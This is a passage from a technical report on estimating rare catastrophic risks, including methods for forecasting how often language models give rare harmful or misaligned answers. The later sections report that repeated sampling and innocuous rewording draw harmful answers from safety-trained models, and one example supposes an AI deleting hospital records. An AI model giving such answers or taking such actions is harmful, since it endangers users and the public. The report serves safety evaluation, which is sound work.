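The result of combining intervals depends on whether the events are assumed to be independent. Suppose a system has two safeguards, each with an estimated 1% chance of failing, and ε is 1% for each. Each safeguard then fails with a probability between 0.99% and 1.99%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,500. Cozman also considers the largest set of distributions that agrees with the separate intervals, which doesn't assume independence. In that set, the chance that both fail ranges from zero to 1.99%.

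When nobody knows anything about Q, an interval reflects that uncertainty better than a single point does, but it's often too wide to be useful. Its width is always ε, however strong the evidence behind p, so its upper end, like a uniformly mixed estimate, is nearly the same whether p is one in a million or one in a billion. If a company's limit for acceptable risk falls inside the interval, the company can't use the interval to decide whether to go ahead.

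More data may not narrow the range of plausible rates when some records are contaminated. If the true rate is one in a million and 1% of the records are contaminated, the observed rate can be anything up to about 1%. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the observed rate can be anything from about 0.1% to 1.1%. An observed rate of 0.5% fits both, even with a billion records. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) analyses a test that chooses between two distributions. Its guarantee requires the distributions to differ by more than 2ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction. For these two rates, ε would have to be below about 0.05%.

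### How much one observation can change an estimate

The influence function measures how sensitive an estimate is to bad data. It gives the effect of adding a tiny share of data at a value z, per unit of weight added. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean, so it grows without limit as z moves away from the mean. For the median, it depends only on which side of the median z lies, so a wildly wrong value does no more damage than a slightly wrong one on the same side. In *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, Huber counts the influence function among the basic tools for judging robust estimates.

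The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be bad before the estimate can go arbitrarily far wrong. Take nine accidents that cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 million dollars. The mean and the median are both 5 million. If somebody types the last figure as 9,000, the mean jumps to 1,004 million and the median stays at 5 million. One bad value can ruin the mean however large the sample is, so its breakdown point is zero. The median's breakdown point is 50%, so in this example five of the nine values would have to be wrong to ruin it.

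Huber's own estimator is a compromise. It counts each observation's distance from the centre in full up to a cutoff c, and counts any larger distance as c. With c = 4 million, the estimate for the nine accidents is 5 million whether the last one cost 9 million or 9,000 million. Statisticians usually choose c so that the method loses little accuracy, perhaps 5%, when the data are clean.

Deleting the outliers and then taking the mean can fail. Loh points out in lecture slides on robust statistics that outliers can be hard to recognize without a robust estimate to begin with, and that several of them can hide one another. Suppose 20 instruments measure a quantity whose true value is 10, and a common rule deletes any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. If one broken instrument reads 100, its reading is 4.4 standard deviations away and the rule deletes it. If three read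 100, they raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so each is only 2.4 standard deviations away and the rule keeps all three.

These robust estimates fail for rare yes-or-no events because they discard the few cases in which the event happened. Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster. If a disaster counts as 1 and a safe flight as 0, the ordinary mean puts the risk at about 1 in 68. The median is zero, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values.

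Robust tests of one forecast against another can fail in a similar way. The usual test multiplies likelihood ratios, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicted each observation than the other did. Chen and colleagues note that one contaminated point can spoil this test. Huber's remedy was to clip each ratio so that no observation counts for too much. If Ann always says one in a million and Ben correctly says one in a thousand, each event shifts the evidence toward Ben by a factor of 1,000, while 1,000 uneventful trials shift it toward Ann by a factor of about 2.7. Clipping the ratios at 2 reduces the factor for each event to 2, so a record with one event in 1,000 trials favours Ann.

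### Giving less weight to observations the model finds improbable

A more flexible method reduces an observation's weight gradually. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. Each observation x pulls on the parameters with a force u(x), the slope of ln f(x), where f(x) is the probability or density that the model gives to x. The fit is the point where the pulls cancel. *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (2019) gives the corresponding condition for the density power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998:

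average of u(x)f(x)^α over the data = average of u(x)f(x)^α under the model

The number α controls the robustness. At α = 0 the weights f(x)^α all equal 1 and the method is maximum likelihood. With a larger α, observations that are improbable under the model count for less. The right-hand side keeps the estimate correct, given enough data, when there is no contamination. *On minimum Bregman divergence inference* (2020) explains that an outlier in this approach is by definition a point to which the model gives a small probability.

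For a normal distribution, the weight of an observation compared with one at the centre is:

| Distance from the centre | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 | 0.007 | 0.00000000001 |

*Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* (2025) applies the method to the tails of distributions and reports that a small α can give strong robustness with little loss of accuracy on clean data.

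For yes-or-no events, the density power divergence gives a family of capped scoring rules. It approaches the log score as α goes to 0 and equals the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, at α = 1. (Parulekar and Liu's α runs the other way.)

The method has no effect when the model is a single unknown probability. Because the scoring rules are proper, the best fit is the observed frequency whatever α is. The Shuttle's record gives 1 in 68 with or without the weights. The weights matter when a curve with a few parameters has to fit many observations, because then some observations can be inconsistent with the rest.

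For example, Danish insurers recorded 109 fires in the 1980s that each cost more than 10 million kroner. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, fitted the same kind of curve to these losses in two ways, by maximum likelihood and by a robust method that limits each observation's influence. A larger value of the curve's shape parameter means a heavier tail, so enormous losses are more likely. The estimate was 0.50 by maximum likelihood and 0.37 by the robust method, a difference of about one standard error.

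The choice of fitting method becomes important far out in the tail. Under the maximum-likelihood fit, 1 in 55 of these large fires should cost more than 100 million kroner, compared with 1 in 104 under the robust fit. For losses above a billion kroner, the probabilities are about 1 in 5,200 and 1 in 42,000. The robust method produced lower probabilities because it gave some of the largest fires very little weight.

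Dell'Aquila and Embrechts defend robust methods against the charge that they discard extreme values. In one of their simulations, 95% of the data came from a distribution with a long right tail and 5% from a cluster of small values. The robust method reduced the weight of the small values but not of the largest ones, which fitted the pattern of the majority. In the Danish fire data, some of the largest losses didn't fit the pattern. They say that an analyst may reasonably want the curve to match those losses, but must decide this openly, using what she knows about the data.

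### Estimating how much of the data is contaminated

Most of these methods reduce the effect of contamination without measuring it. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) estimates ε together with the model. The weights above, f(x) raised to a small power, illustrate the idea. If the model is right and the data are clean, the average weight should be close to the value the model predicts. Outliers far from the rest add almost nothing to this average, so an average 5% below the predicted value suggests that about 5% of the data are contaminated.

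This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who say that nobody can estimate ε when Q is unspecified. The difference is that this method relies on an assumption about where the outliers lie, and it works well only when they lie mostly where the model gives low probability. If the outliers' average weight is half that of clean data, the estimate for 5% contamination is 2.5%. If Q is identical to P, contamination leaves no trace, and the estimate of ε is zero.

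Fujisawa and colleagues prove that adding a tiny share of outliers has only a limited effect on the posterior distribution over the model's parameters, however extreme the outliers are. They also prove that as the number of observations n grows, the posterior's average loss approaches the best achievable loss at a rate of 1/√n. The best fit to the contaminated data may still differ from the truth, but the squared distance between them is at most a constant times ε, the share of outliers, times the outliers' average weight. The error can therefore be small even if a fixed share of the data is bad.

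The last guarantee is the most useful, but its conditions are demanding. The observations must be independent, fewer than half of them may be contaminated, the model must be exactly right for the rest, and the loss must curve upward in every direction near the best fit. For a rare catastrophe, the requirement that the model be exactly right is the hardest to accept, because nobody has checked whether a model that fits ordinary days also describes the worst day in a century.

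The method also ranks observations by how suspicious they are. It draws many plausible pairs of model and ε from the posterior, flags the worst-fitting fraction ε of observations for each pair, and reports how often each observation was flagged. An investigator can start with those flagged most often. This is probably the best use of robust methods in risk assessment, because it directs attention to the strange cases instead of removing them.

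### When the outlier is the evidence

Suppose a factory's daily losses follow a normal distribution, P, except that on one day in 1,000 something goes badly wrong and the loss comes from another distribution, Q, whose losses are all more than ten standard deviations above the average. A perfect robust method would recover P exactly, and would therefore put the chance of such a loss at about one in 10²³, when the true chance is one in 1,000. The owner wants to know about the mixture of P and Q, because nearly all the danger comes from Q.

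Banks have argued about this problem for years because they must hold reserves against extreme losses. Value at Risk at the 99% level is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only 1% of the time. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses in that worst 1%. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) reports both for a real portfolio, based on 1,000 loss scenarios. Value at Risk was $8.9 million and expected shortfall was $9.3 million. Adding one scenario with a loss of $20 million would raise expected shortfall by about $1.1 million, and adding one with a loss of $1 billion would raise it by about $99 million. Value at Risk would rise by the same small amount in both cases, because it depends on how many losses exceed it, not on their size.

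Cont and colleagues show that robustness to outliers generally conflicts with another requirement for a good risk measure, that the measured risk of two combined portfolios should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Among the kinds of measure they study, those that meet this requirement are not robust when calculated directly from past losses. Value at Risk is robust but fails the requirement. Suppose two independent investments each have a 0.7% chance of losing $100 million. At the 99% level, the Value at Risk of each is zero, and would be zero however large the loss, because the loss has a probability below 1%. Together they have a 1.4% chance of at least one loss, so their combined Value at Risk is $100 million.

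Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, conclude that the classical definition of robustness is unsuitable for measuring risk. They replace it with an index that allows degrees of robustness, so that an analyst can trade robustness against sensitivity to the tail. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014) explains that the classical definition is unsuitable because it would essentially prevent a risk measure from distinguishing between different kinds of tail.

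Whether to trust an outlier depends on which assumption is in doubt, the one about the quantity being measured or the one about the measurement error. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, consider both cases in a simple setting, where someone measures an unknown quantity with random error. Suppose she expects the quantity to be near zero and is as unsure about it as about the measurement. The standard Bayesian estimate is then half the reading, so a reading of 10 gives an estimate of 5.

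If she doubts her expectations, she can limit how far they pull the estimate away from the reading. With a limit of 1.5, a reading of 2 still gives an estimate of 1, but a reading of 10 gives 8.5, so the extreme reading counts for more than it would without the limit. If she doubts the instrument instead, she should treat a reading of 10 as a probable glitch and keep the estimate close to zero.

Koenker and Gu choose the estimate that does best on average under the original expectations, subject to a cap on the worst-case error. This is equivalent to applying the contamination model to the expectations and minimizing the average error under the worst Q. In one example, the quantity is expected to be either −2 or 2, and ε is 20%. The worst-case average squared error is then about 1.67, compared with 1 for believing every reading and no limit for the standard Bayesian estimate. They find that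 the cap reduces accuracy only slightly when the original expectations are right.

The same reasoning applies to a report of a disaster. Suppose a log entry says that an AI system deleted a hospital's records during a test. One entry in a million reports such an event falsely, and the developer's model puts the probability of a real event at one in a billion. If the model is right, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the entry is a mistake. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and such events happen once in 10,000 tests. The chance of a real event is then about one in 100,000, and the odds are 10 to 1 that the entry is true.

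A developer should treat an outlier as an error when there is a known way the error could occur and the error is common compared with the event, allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. A typing mistake or a mix-up of units is usually easy to confirm. If several independent records show that the event happened, it belongs in the estimate, however low a probability the model gave it. Deleting an event only because the model gave it a low probability removes evidence against the model.

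### Pooling ten forecasts

The same choice arises when several people forecast one event. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and a tenth says 10%. The mean is 1%, and the median is one in a million. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds:

(9 × −13.82 − 2.20)/10 = −12.65

This corresponds to about 3 in a million. The choice of pooling rule changes the answer by a factor of up to 10,000.

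Each rule implies an opinion about the tenth expert. Suppose that either she is right and the chance is 10%, or the other nine are right and it is one in a million. The pooled forecast then shows how likely it is that she is right:

| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast | Implied chance that the tenth expert is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3 in a million | 1 in 46,000 |
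| Median | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest forecasts | 1 in a million | 0 |

The mean is the natural choice if the experts rely on different models and each is equally likely to have the right one. Neyman adds that it is simple and often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data. It also gives some weight to a lone expert who is right, because the mean of ten forecasts is at least a tenth of any one of them. But one careless person can raise the estimate 10,000-fold.

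Averaging log-odds makes sense if the experts have different evidence. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed she checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but averaging the probabilities gives that bed only 49.98%. Averaging log-odds gives it 94.6%. According to Neyman, averaging log-odds has typically done better than averaging probabilities on real forecasts.

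This rule averages the strength of the evidence. If the experts' evidence doesn't overlap at all, forecasters should add it up instead, which is why some extremize after pooling. This is dangerous with tiny probabilities. If all ten experts started from a 1% chance and each then saw entirely separate evidence, adding it up would give a probability of about 10⁻³⁷. But the nine low forecasts may all rely on one safety report, in which case adding would count that report nine times.

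Very low forecasts also have a large effect on an average of log-odds. If nine experts say 10% and the tenth says one in a million, the result is 3.4%, compared with 9% for the mean. If the tenth says zero, the result is zero whatever the others say. Averaging log-odds therefore offers some protection against a single alarmist but none against a single expert who is far too confident that nothing will happen.

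The median resists extreme answers in both directions, since bad answers can push it to an arbitrary value only if they come from more than half the experts. It is the best choice when an extreme answer probably means that somebody misread the question, misplaced a decimal point or wants to manipulate the result. But if a minority is better informed, the median ignores how extreme their answers are. The 2026 expert panel's 0.08% for a catastrophe under slow AI progress is a median, so it would be the same whether the most worried tenth of the experts had said 1% or 90%.

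Tests on ordinary questions can't show whether the mean, the median or a trimmed mean is the best way to combine forecasts. Alur and colleagues ran their AI forecaster ten times on each question and compared several ways of combining the answers. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest answers 0.1142. All three did better than a single run, which scored 0.1182.

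The differences between the three rules are tiny, and a serious failure on rare events would hardly change the Brier score. Suppose the true probability in the ten-expert example is 1%. Using the median instead of the mean then adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss. If one question in 20 were like this, the median's average score would be worse by 0.000005, a fortieth of the measured difference between the median and the mean.

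The runs also came from one system, and Alur and colleagues attribute its outliers partly to the randomness of language models. Dropping a random outlier loses no information, but an expert who disagrees with nine others may have noticed something they missed. This test included no such expert.

Alur and colleagues also tried investigating the disagreements. When a language model read all ten forecasts and their reasoning and then chose its own number, the score worsened to 0.1168. They found that such models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. When the model instead looked for the points in dispute, searched for information about them and changed the mean only if it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125. The equivalent with human experts is to ask the tenth one for her reasons before choosing a rule, because the median is right if she misread the question, but even the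 mean may be too low if she has found a flaw in the report that the others relied on.

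## Heavy-tailed models and extrapolation to events not yet seen

Mixing, tempering and pooling all adjust existing probabilities. If they come from a statistical model, the forecaster can instead change the model so that its tail shrinks more slowly. In the factory example, a normal distribution gave a loss of ten standard deviations a probability of about one in 10²³. Other distributions describe ordinary days almost as well but give such a loss a far higher probability.

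### Normal and heavy tails

The tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The Student-t distribution has a similar bell shape, but far from the centre its tail shrinks only as a power of the distance, so statisticians call it heavy-tailed. A parameter called the degrees of freedom sets the power. With 5 degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance divides the tail probability by about 32 (2⁵). With more degrees of freedom, the tail gets lighter and approaches that of the normal distribution.

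The table gives the chance of a value more than a certain distance above the mean. All three distributions have the same standard deviation.

| Distance in standard deviations | Normal | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 620 |
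| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,800 |

The normal distribution and the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom are hard to tell apart at two standard deviations. At five, the Student-t probability is about 2,300 times higher, so it overestimates the risk by that factor if the normal distribution is correct.

Fairly unusual observations can help the forecaster choose between a normal distribution and a Student-t. Among 1,000 observations, the normal distribution predicts one or two that are more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom predicts about six. By contrast, the forecaster has no data for setting the weight in uniform mixing until the first real surprise. However, observations support a fitted curve only over roughly the range they cover, and beyond that the forecaster assumes the same curve continues.

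Heavy tails can also come from doubt about a light-tailed model. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution, and its standard deviation is probably 1 but has a 10% chance of being 3. The chance of a loss more than 5 above the mean is then

0.9 × 0.0000003 + 0.1 × 0.048 ≈ 0.5%

compared with 1 in 3.5 million if the standard deviation is certainly 1. Averaging over a suitable range of standard deviations produces exactly the Student-t distribution.

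### The generalized Pareto distribution

When a forecaster fits one distribution to all the data, the ordinary values largely determine the tail, because there are so many of them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails, offers an alternative called peaks over threshold: fit a separate curve to the values above a high threshold t and ignore the rest. As Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, explain, under a standard assumption the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that a value above t exceeds it by more than y is then

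(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess y, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail shrinks. If ξ is positive, the tail shrinks as a power of y. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, the excess has a largest possible value.

Suppose 1% of a company's AI incidents cost more than $1 million, and σ is also $1 million. The table shows the chance that an incident costs more than $2 million or more than $21 million.

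| Shape ξ | More than $2 million | More than $21 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1 in 290 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 49 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 5.9 million |
| 0.25 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,100 |

The shape parameter ξ hardly matters just above the threshold, where most of the data lie, but it largely determines the extrapolation. It is also hard to estimate. With n values above the threshold, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n, so 100 expensive incidents and an estimate of 0.25 give a standard error of 0.125. Within two standard errors of that estimate, ξ ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the chance of a $21 million incident ranges from 1 in 49 billion to 1 in 12,000. The curve fitted to the Danish fire losses was also a generalized Pareto distribution, which is why a small change in its shape mattered so much for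 the largest fires.

An example by Allen and colleagues shows that a positive shape can also come from hidden differences between cases. Suppose each incident's cost has an exponential tail, but the rate at which the tail shrinks varies between incidents. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25, costs across all incidents follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.25. An analyst who gave every incident the average rate would get ξ = 0 and a far lower estimate of the largest costs.

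### Forecasting a model's worst answers

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a particular bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability. They use extreme value theory to predict the highest elicitation probability among the many queries a model will receive after release, based on the few that its developer has tested.

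They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. If the scores have an exponential tail, the far end of this plot is a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. (This fixes ξ at zero on the scale of the scores, which avoids having to estimate it.)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third, to 6.1, the worst of 10,000 queries has a probability of about 1 in 460. After one more fall of a third, the worst of 100,000 has a probability of about 1 in 60.

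Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared their method with a lighter-tailed one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
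| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The exponential tail did better on all three, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal tail. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the exponential tail tended to err on the side of caution.

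The gap is widest for the share of dangerous queries, because a forecast that puts the extreme probabilities moderately too low implies that almost no query crosses the danger level. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested how often system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude with the exponential tail and 4.10 with the normal tail.

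Most of these tests tracked the probability of one fixed harmful text, because that probability can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling. They didn't count the same information in different words. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating six orders of magnitude, using a line that depends on only ten points.

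### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the related problem of estimating how likely a model's output is to have a given yes-or-no property, when it is known exactly how the inputs are generated. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of a small model and had to estimate probabilities so low that plain sampling would nearly always return zero, whether the true probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

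One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose someone wants to measure the chance of rolling ten sixes with ten dice, which is about 1 in 60 million. She could use loaded dice that land on six half the time, so that ten sixes come up about once in 1,024 throws. Fair dice land on six only a third as often, so she counts each success as (1/3)¹⁰ of a success:

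1/1,024 × 1/59,049 ≈ 1 in 60 million

The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates. Wu and Hilton's simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target word's score and the highest score of any word. Their more elaborate version, QLD, was one of the two competitive methods in the scoring-rule tests described earlier. It splits each observed internal state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns about 65,000 real states into more than four billion artificial ones.

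Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat extrapolation and that both beat plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu tested the same models and found the reverse order. They had fixed an error in QLD's code and stopped using the fitted formula that adjusted importance sampling's many estimates of zero. Extrapolation has an advantage when nobody can find an input that triggers the rare output, because importance sampling then has no examples to count.

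Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, splits a rare event into more likely steps. It starts with 2,000 internal states and scores each by how close the model is to producing the target word. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and randomly changes the copies without letting any score fall below the cutoff. It repeats this until the states produce the word. Each step has a probability of 40%, so fifteen steps reach 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million.

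The random moves have to follow an assumed distribution of internal states, known as the prior. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. In tuning tests on more common words, versions with a normal prior had a median loss 5.12 times that of matching Student-t versions. The tail mattered even more on their hardest kind of input, random hexadecimal characters. They counted how many of 12 target words received an estimate at least 1,000 times too low:

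| Prior | Share of severe underestimates |
| --- | --- |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The prior made little difference on two other kinds of input. The default prior also treats the 512 coordinates of an internal state as independent. A prior that lets many coordinates be extreme together removed the 8%, but this result is for a single word.

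Repeating the calculation would not have exposed these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times per word, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. An estimate can vary very little between runs and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000, because every run uses the same prior. They didn't test whether the same prior suits large modern models.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues apply importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This lets them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 answers from plain sampling would have a 95% chance of containing no bad one. Their method needed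 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

These tests show that sampling one answer per query can miss most of the requests that would eventually draw a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocuous rewording also changed the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request, another model's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings.

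Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest rates among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some in both groups, and the test provides little evidence about requests of a new kind. The method also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never misbehaves will seem to misbehave at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

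### Tail calibration

Users of heavy-tailed models need a way to check the tail. Allen and colleagues propose a standard called tail calibration, which has two parts. The first, occurrence, requires values above a high threshold to be as common as forecast. To check this, a forecaster divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises.

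The second part is severity. Values that exceed the threshold should do so by about as much as the forecasts predict. If forecasts give a 4% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 15 mm, about a quarter of the days above 10 mm should also be above 15 mm.

Forecasts of a quantity can pass the usual calibration test, in which the right share of outcomes must fall below each forecast percentile, and still fail badly in the tail. Suppose that each day an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin to choose her forecast. On heads she predicts that the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and on tails anywhere from 0 to 2. The outcome always falls in the upper half of the first range and the lower half of the second, so over many days the two errors cancel and she passes the test exactly.

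But the true chance of an outcome above 0.99 is 1%. She forecasts 0.5% on heads and 50.5% on tails, an average of 25.5%. So on average she overestimates the chance about 25-fold, and the factor grows as the threshold approaches 1.

A stricter standard, which requires outcomes to match each separate forecast distribution, does imply tail calibration. This standard is usually hard to check because a forecaster rarely issues the same distribution enough times to test it.

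Average scores don't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. For example, if a forecaster mixes a heavy-tailed distribution into a correct normal forecast with a weight of one in a billion, her log loss rises by at most about a billionth of a nat. But far enough into the tail, the heavy-tailed part accounts for nearly all the remaining probability.

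The same thing happened with real rainfall forecasts. Allen and colleagues compared two ways of correcting a weather model at 112 European stations. One used a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, and the other used a distribution from extreme value theory. The logistic forecasts scored about 1% better overall, but their tails were much too light. The extreme-value forecasts were far better calibrated in the tail, though they didn't pass every statistical test. The highest threshold, 15 mm, was at about the 99.5th percentile, so the check covered only events with a frequency of roughly 1 in 200.

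### Training a model for its tail

Given enough data, training with any strictly proper scoring rule recovers the true distribution if the model can represent it. Because real models can't represent it, training produces a compromise that favours ordinary outcomes. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried to change this compromise by adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the usual training score.

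They tested this on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. About 2.5% of the winds exceeded their threshold of 12.5 metres per second. The usual training score adds up the Brier scores for exceeding each possible wind speed. As an alternative to the penalty, they changed this score to give extra weight to speeds above the threshold. The table compares both methods with ordinary training.

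| Model | Method | Tail calibration error | Overall score | Overall calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple regression | Penalty | 65% lower | 4.8% worse | 187% higher |
| Simple regression | Extra weight | 45% lower | 0.1% worse | 14% higher |
| Neural network | Penalty | 2% lower | 0.1% worse | 16% higher |
| Neural network | Extra weight | 49% lower | 0.1% worse | 10% lower |
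| Generative model | Penalty | 57% lower | 1.0% worse | 42% higher |
| Generative model | Extra weight | 49% lower | 0.2% worse | 1% lower |

The 187% increase is less serious than it looks, because the simple model's overall calibration error was small to begin with and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, extra weight was the better trade-off in this study, since it cut the tail error by nearly half in every model and barely worsened the overall score.

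Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times with the ordinary score, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had nearly the same overall score and calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. A developer who picked a network by its average score would therefore get good or bad tail calibration almost at random. Both the penalty and the extra weight made the networks' tails much more alike.

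### When there is nothing to extrapolate from

Each of these methods requires either a defined source of inputs or a record of near-misses. Wu and Hilton's methods require an exact description of the inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. Peaks over threshold requires that the catastrophe can be measured on the same scale as smaller events of the same kind that have already happened.

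The measured erosion of the Space Shuttle's booster seals provided a scale for near-misses. Nobody can describe the distribution of situations that might lead to an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, and it isn't clear which smaller incidents would count as near-misses.

Extrapolating from the wrong kinds of incidents can give a precise but irrelevant answer. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 incidents of familiar kinds, and a generalized Pareto fit puts the chance that an incident costs more than $10 billion at 1 in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, an unfamiliar kind could still make up as much as 0.3% of incidents. If one in a hundred of those cost more than $10 billion, the chance per incident would be about 1 in 33,000, or 300 times the extrapolated figure. Fitting a heavier tail to the familiar incidents might happen to cover the difference, but the developer could not tell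 from the data how heavy to make it.

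## What protection costs when decisions depend on the estimate

Correcting a small probability is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. The precaution is worth buying when it costs less than the expected loss pL, which gives the threshold used earlier to compare scoring rules:

p > C/L

If a safeguard costs $1 million and the accident it prevents would cost $10 billion, the safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the accident is above 1 in 10,000. An error in the estimate changes this decision only if it moves the estimate across that threshold.

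Different users have different thresholds, so Dimitriadis and colleagues plot a forecaster's average loss at every threshold from 0 to 1 in what they call a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, every user should prefer that forecaster. For example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's solar flare forecasts beat the Korean agency's at every threshold. If two curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the user's threshold.

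The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score gives great weight to small differences between small probabilities, a value judgment he called "unacceptable". His objection is reasonable for someone whose threshold for acting is 50%, but a developer whose threshold is 1 in 10,000 would decide differently at 1 in a million than at 1 in 1,000.

### What a floor costs and what it saves

Suppose a regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 per system and puts a floor of 0.5% under every estimate. Every system then fails, because the floor is 50 times the limit. Careful analysis can't change the verdict, so nobody has a reason to pay for it.

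Without any correction, a system with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 can get an estimate of 1 in a million and pass easily, although its risk is ten times the limit. With the costs above, the developer saves $1 million on the safeguard but takes on an expected loss of $10 million.

Suppose 100 systems each have an estimated risk of 1 in a million. The estimate is right for 90 of them, but the other ten have a true risk of 1 in 1,000. The safeguard works perfectly, and developers buy it for every system that fails.

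| Policy | Safeguards bought | Expected total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the estimates | 0 | $100.9 million |
| Put a floor of 0.5% under them | 100 | $100 million |
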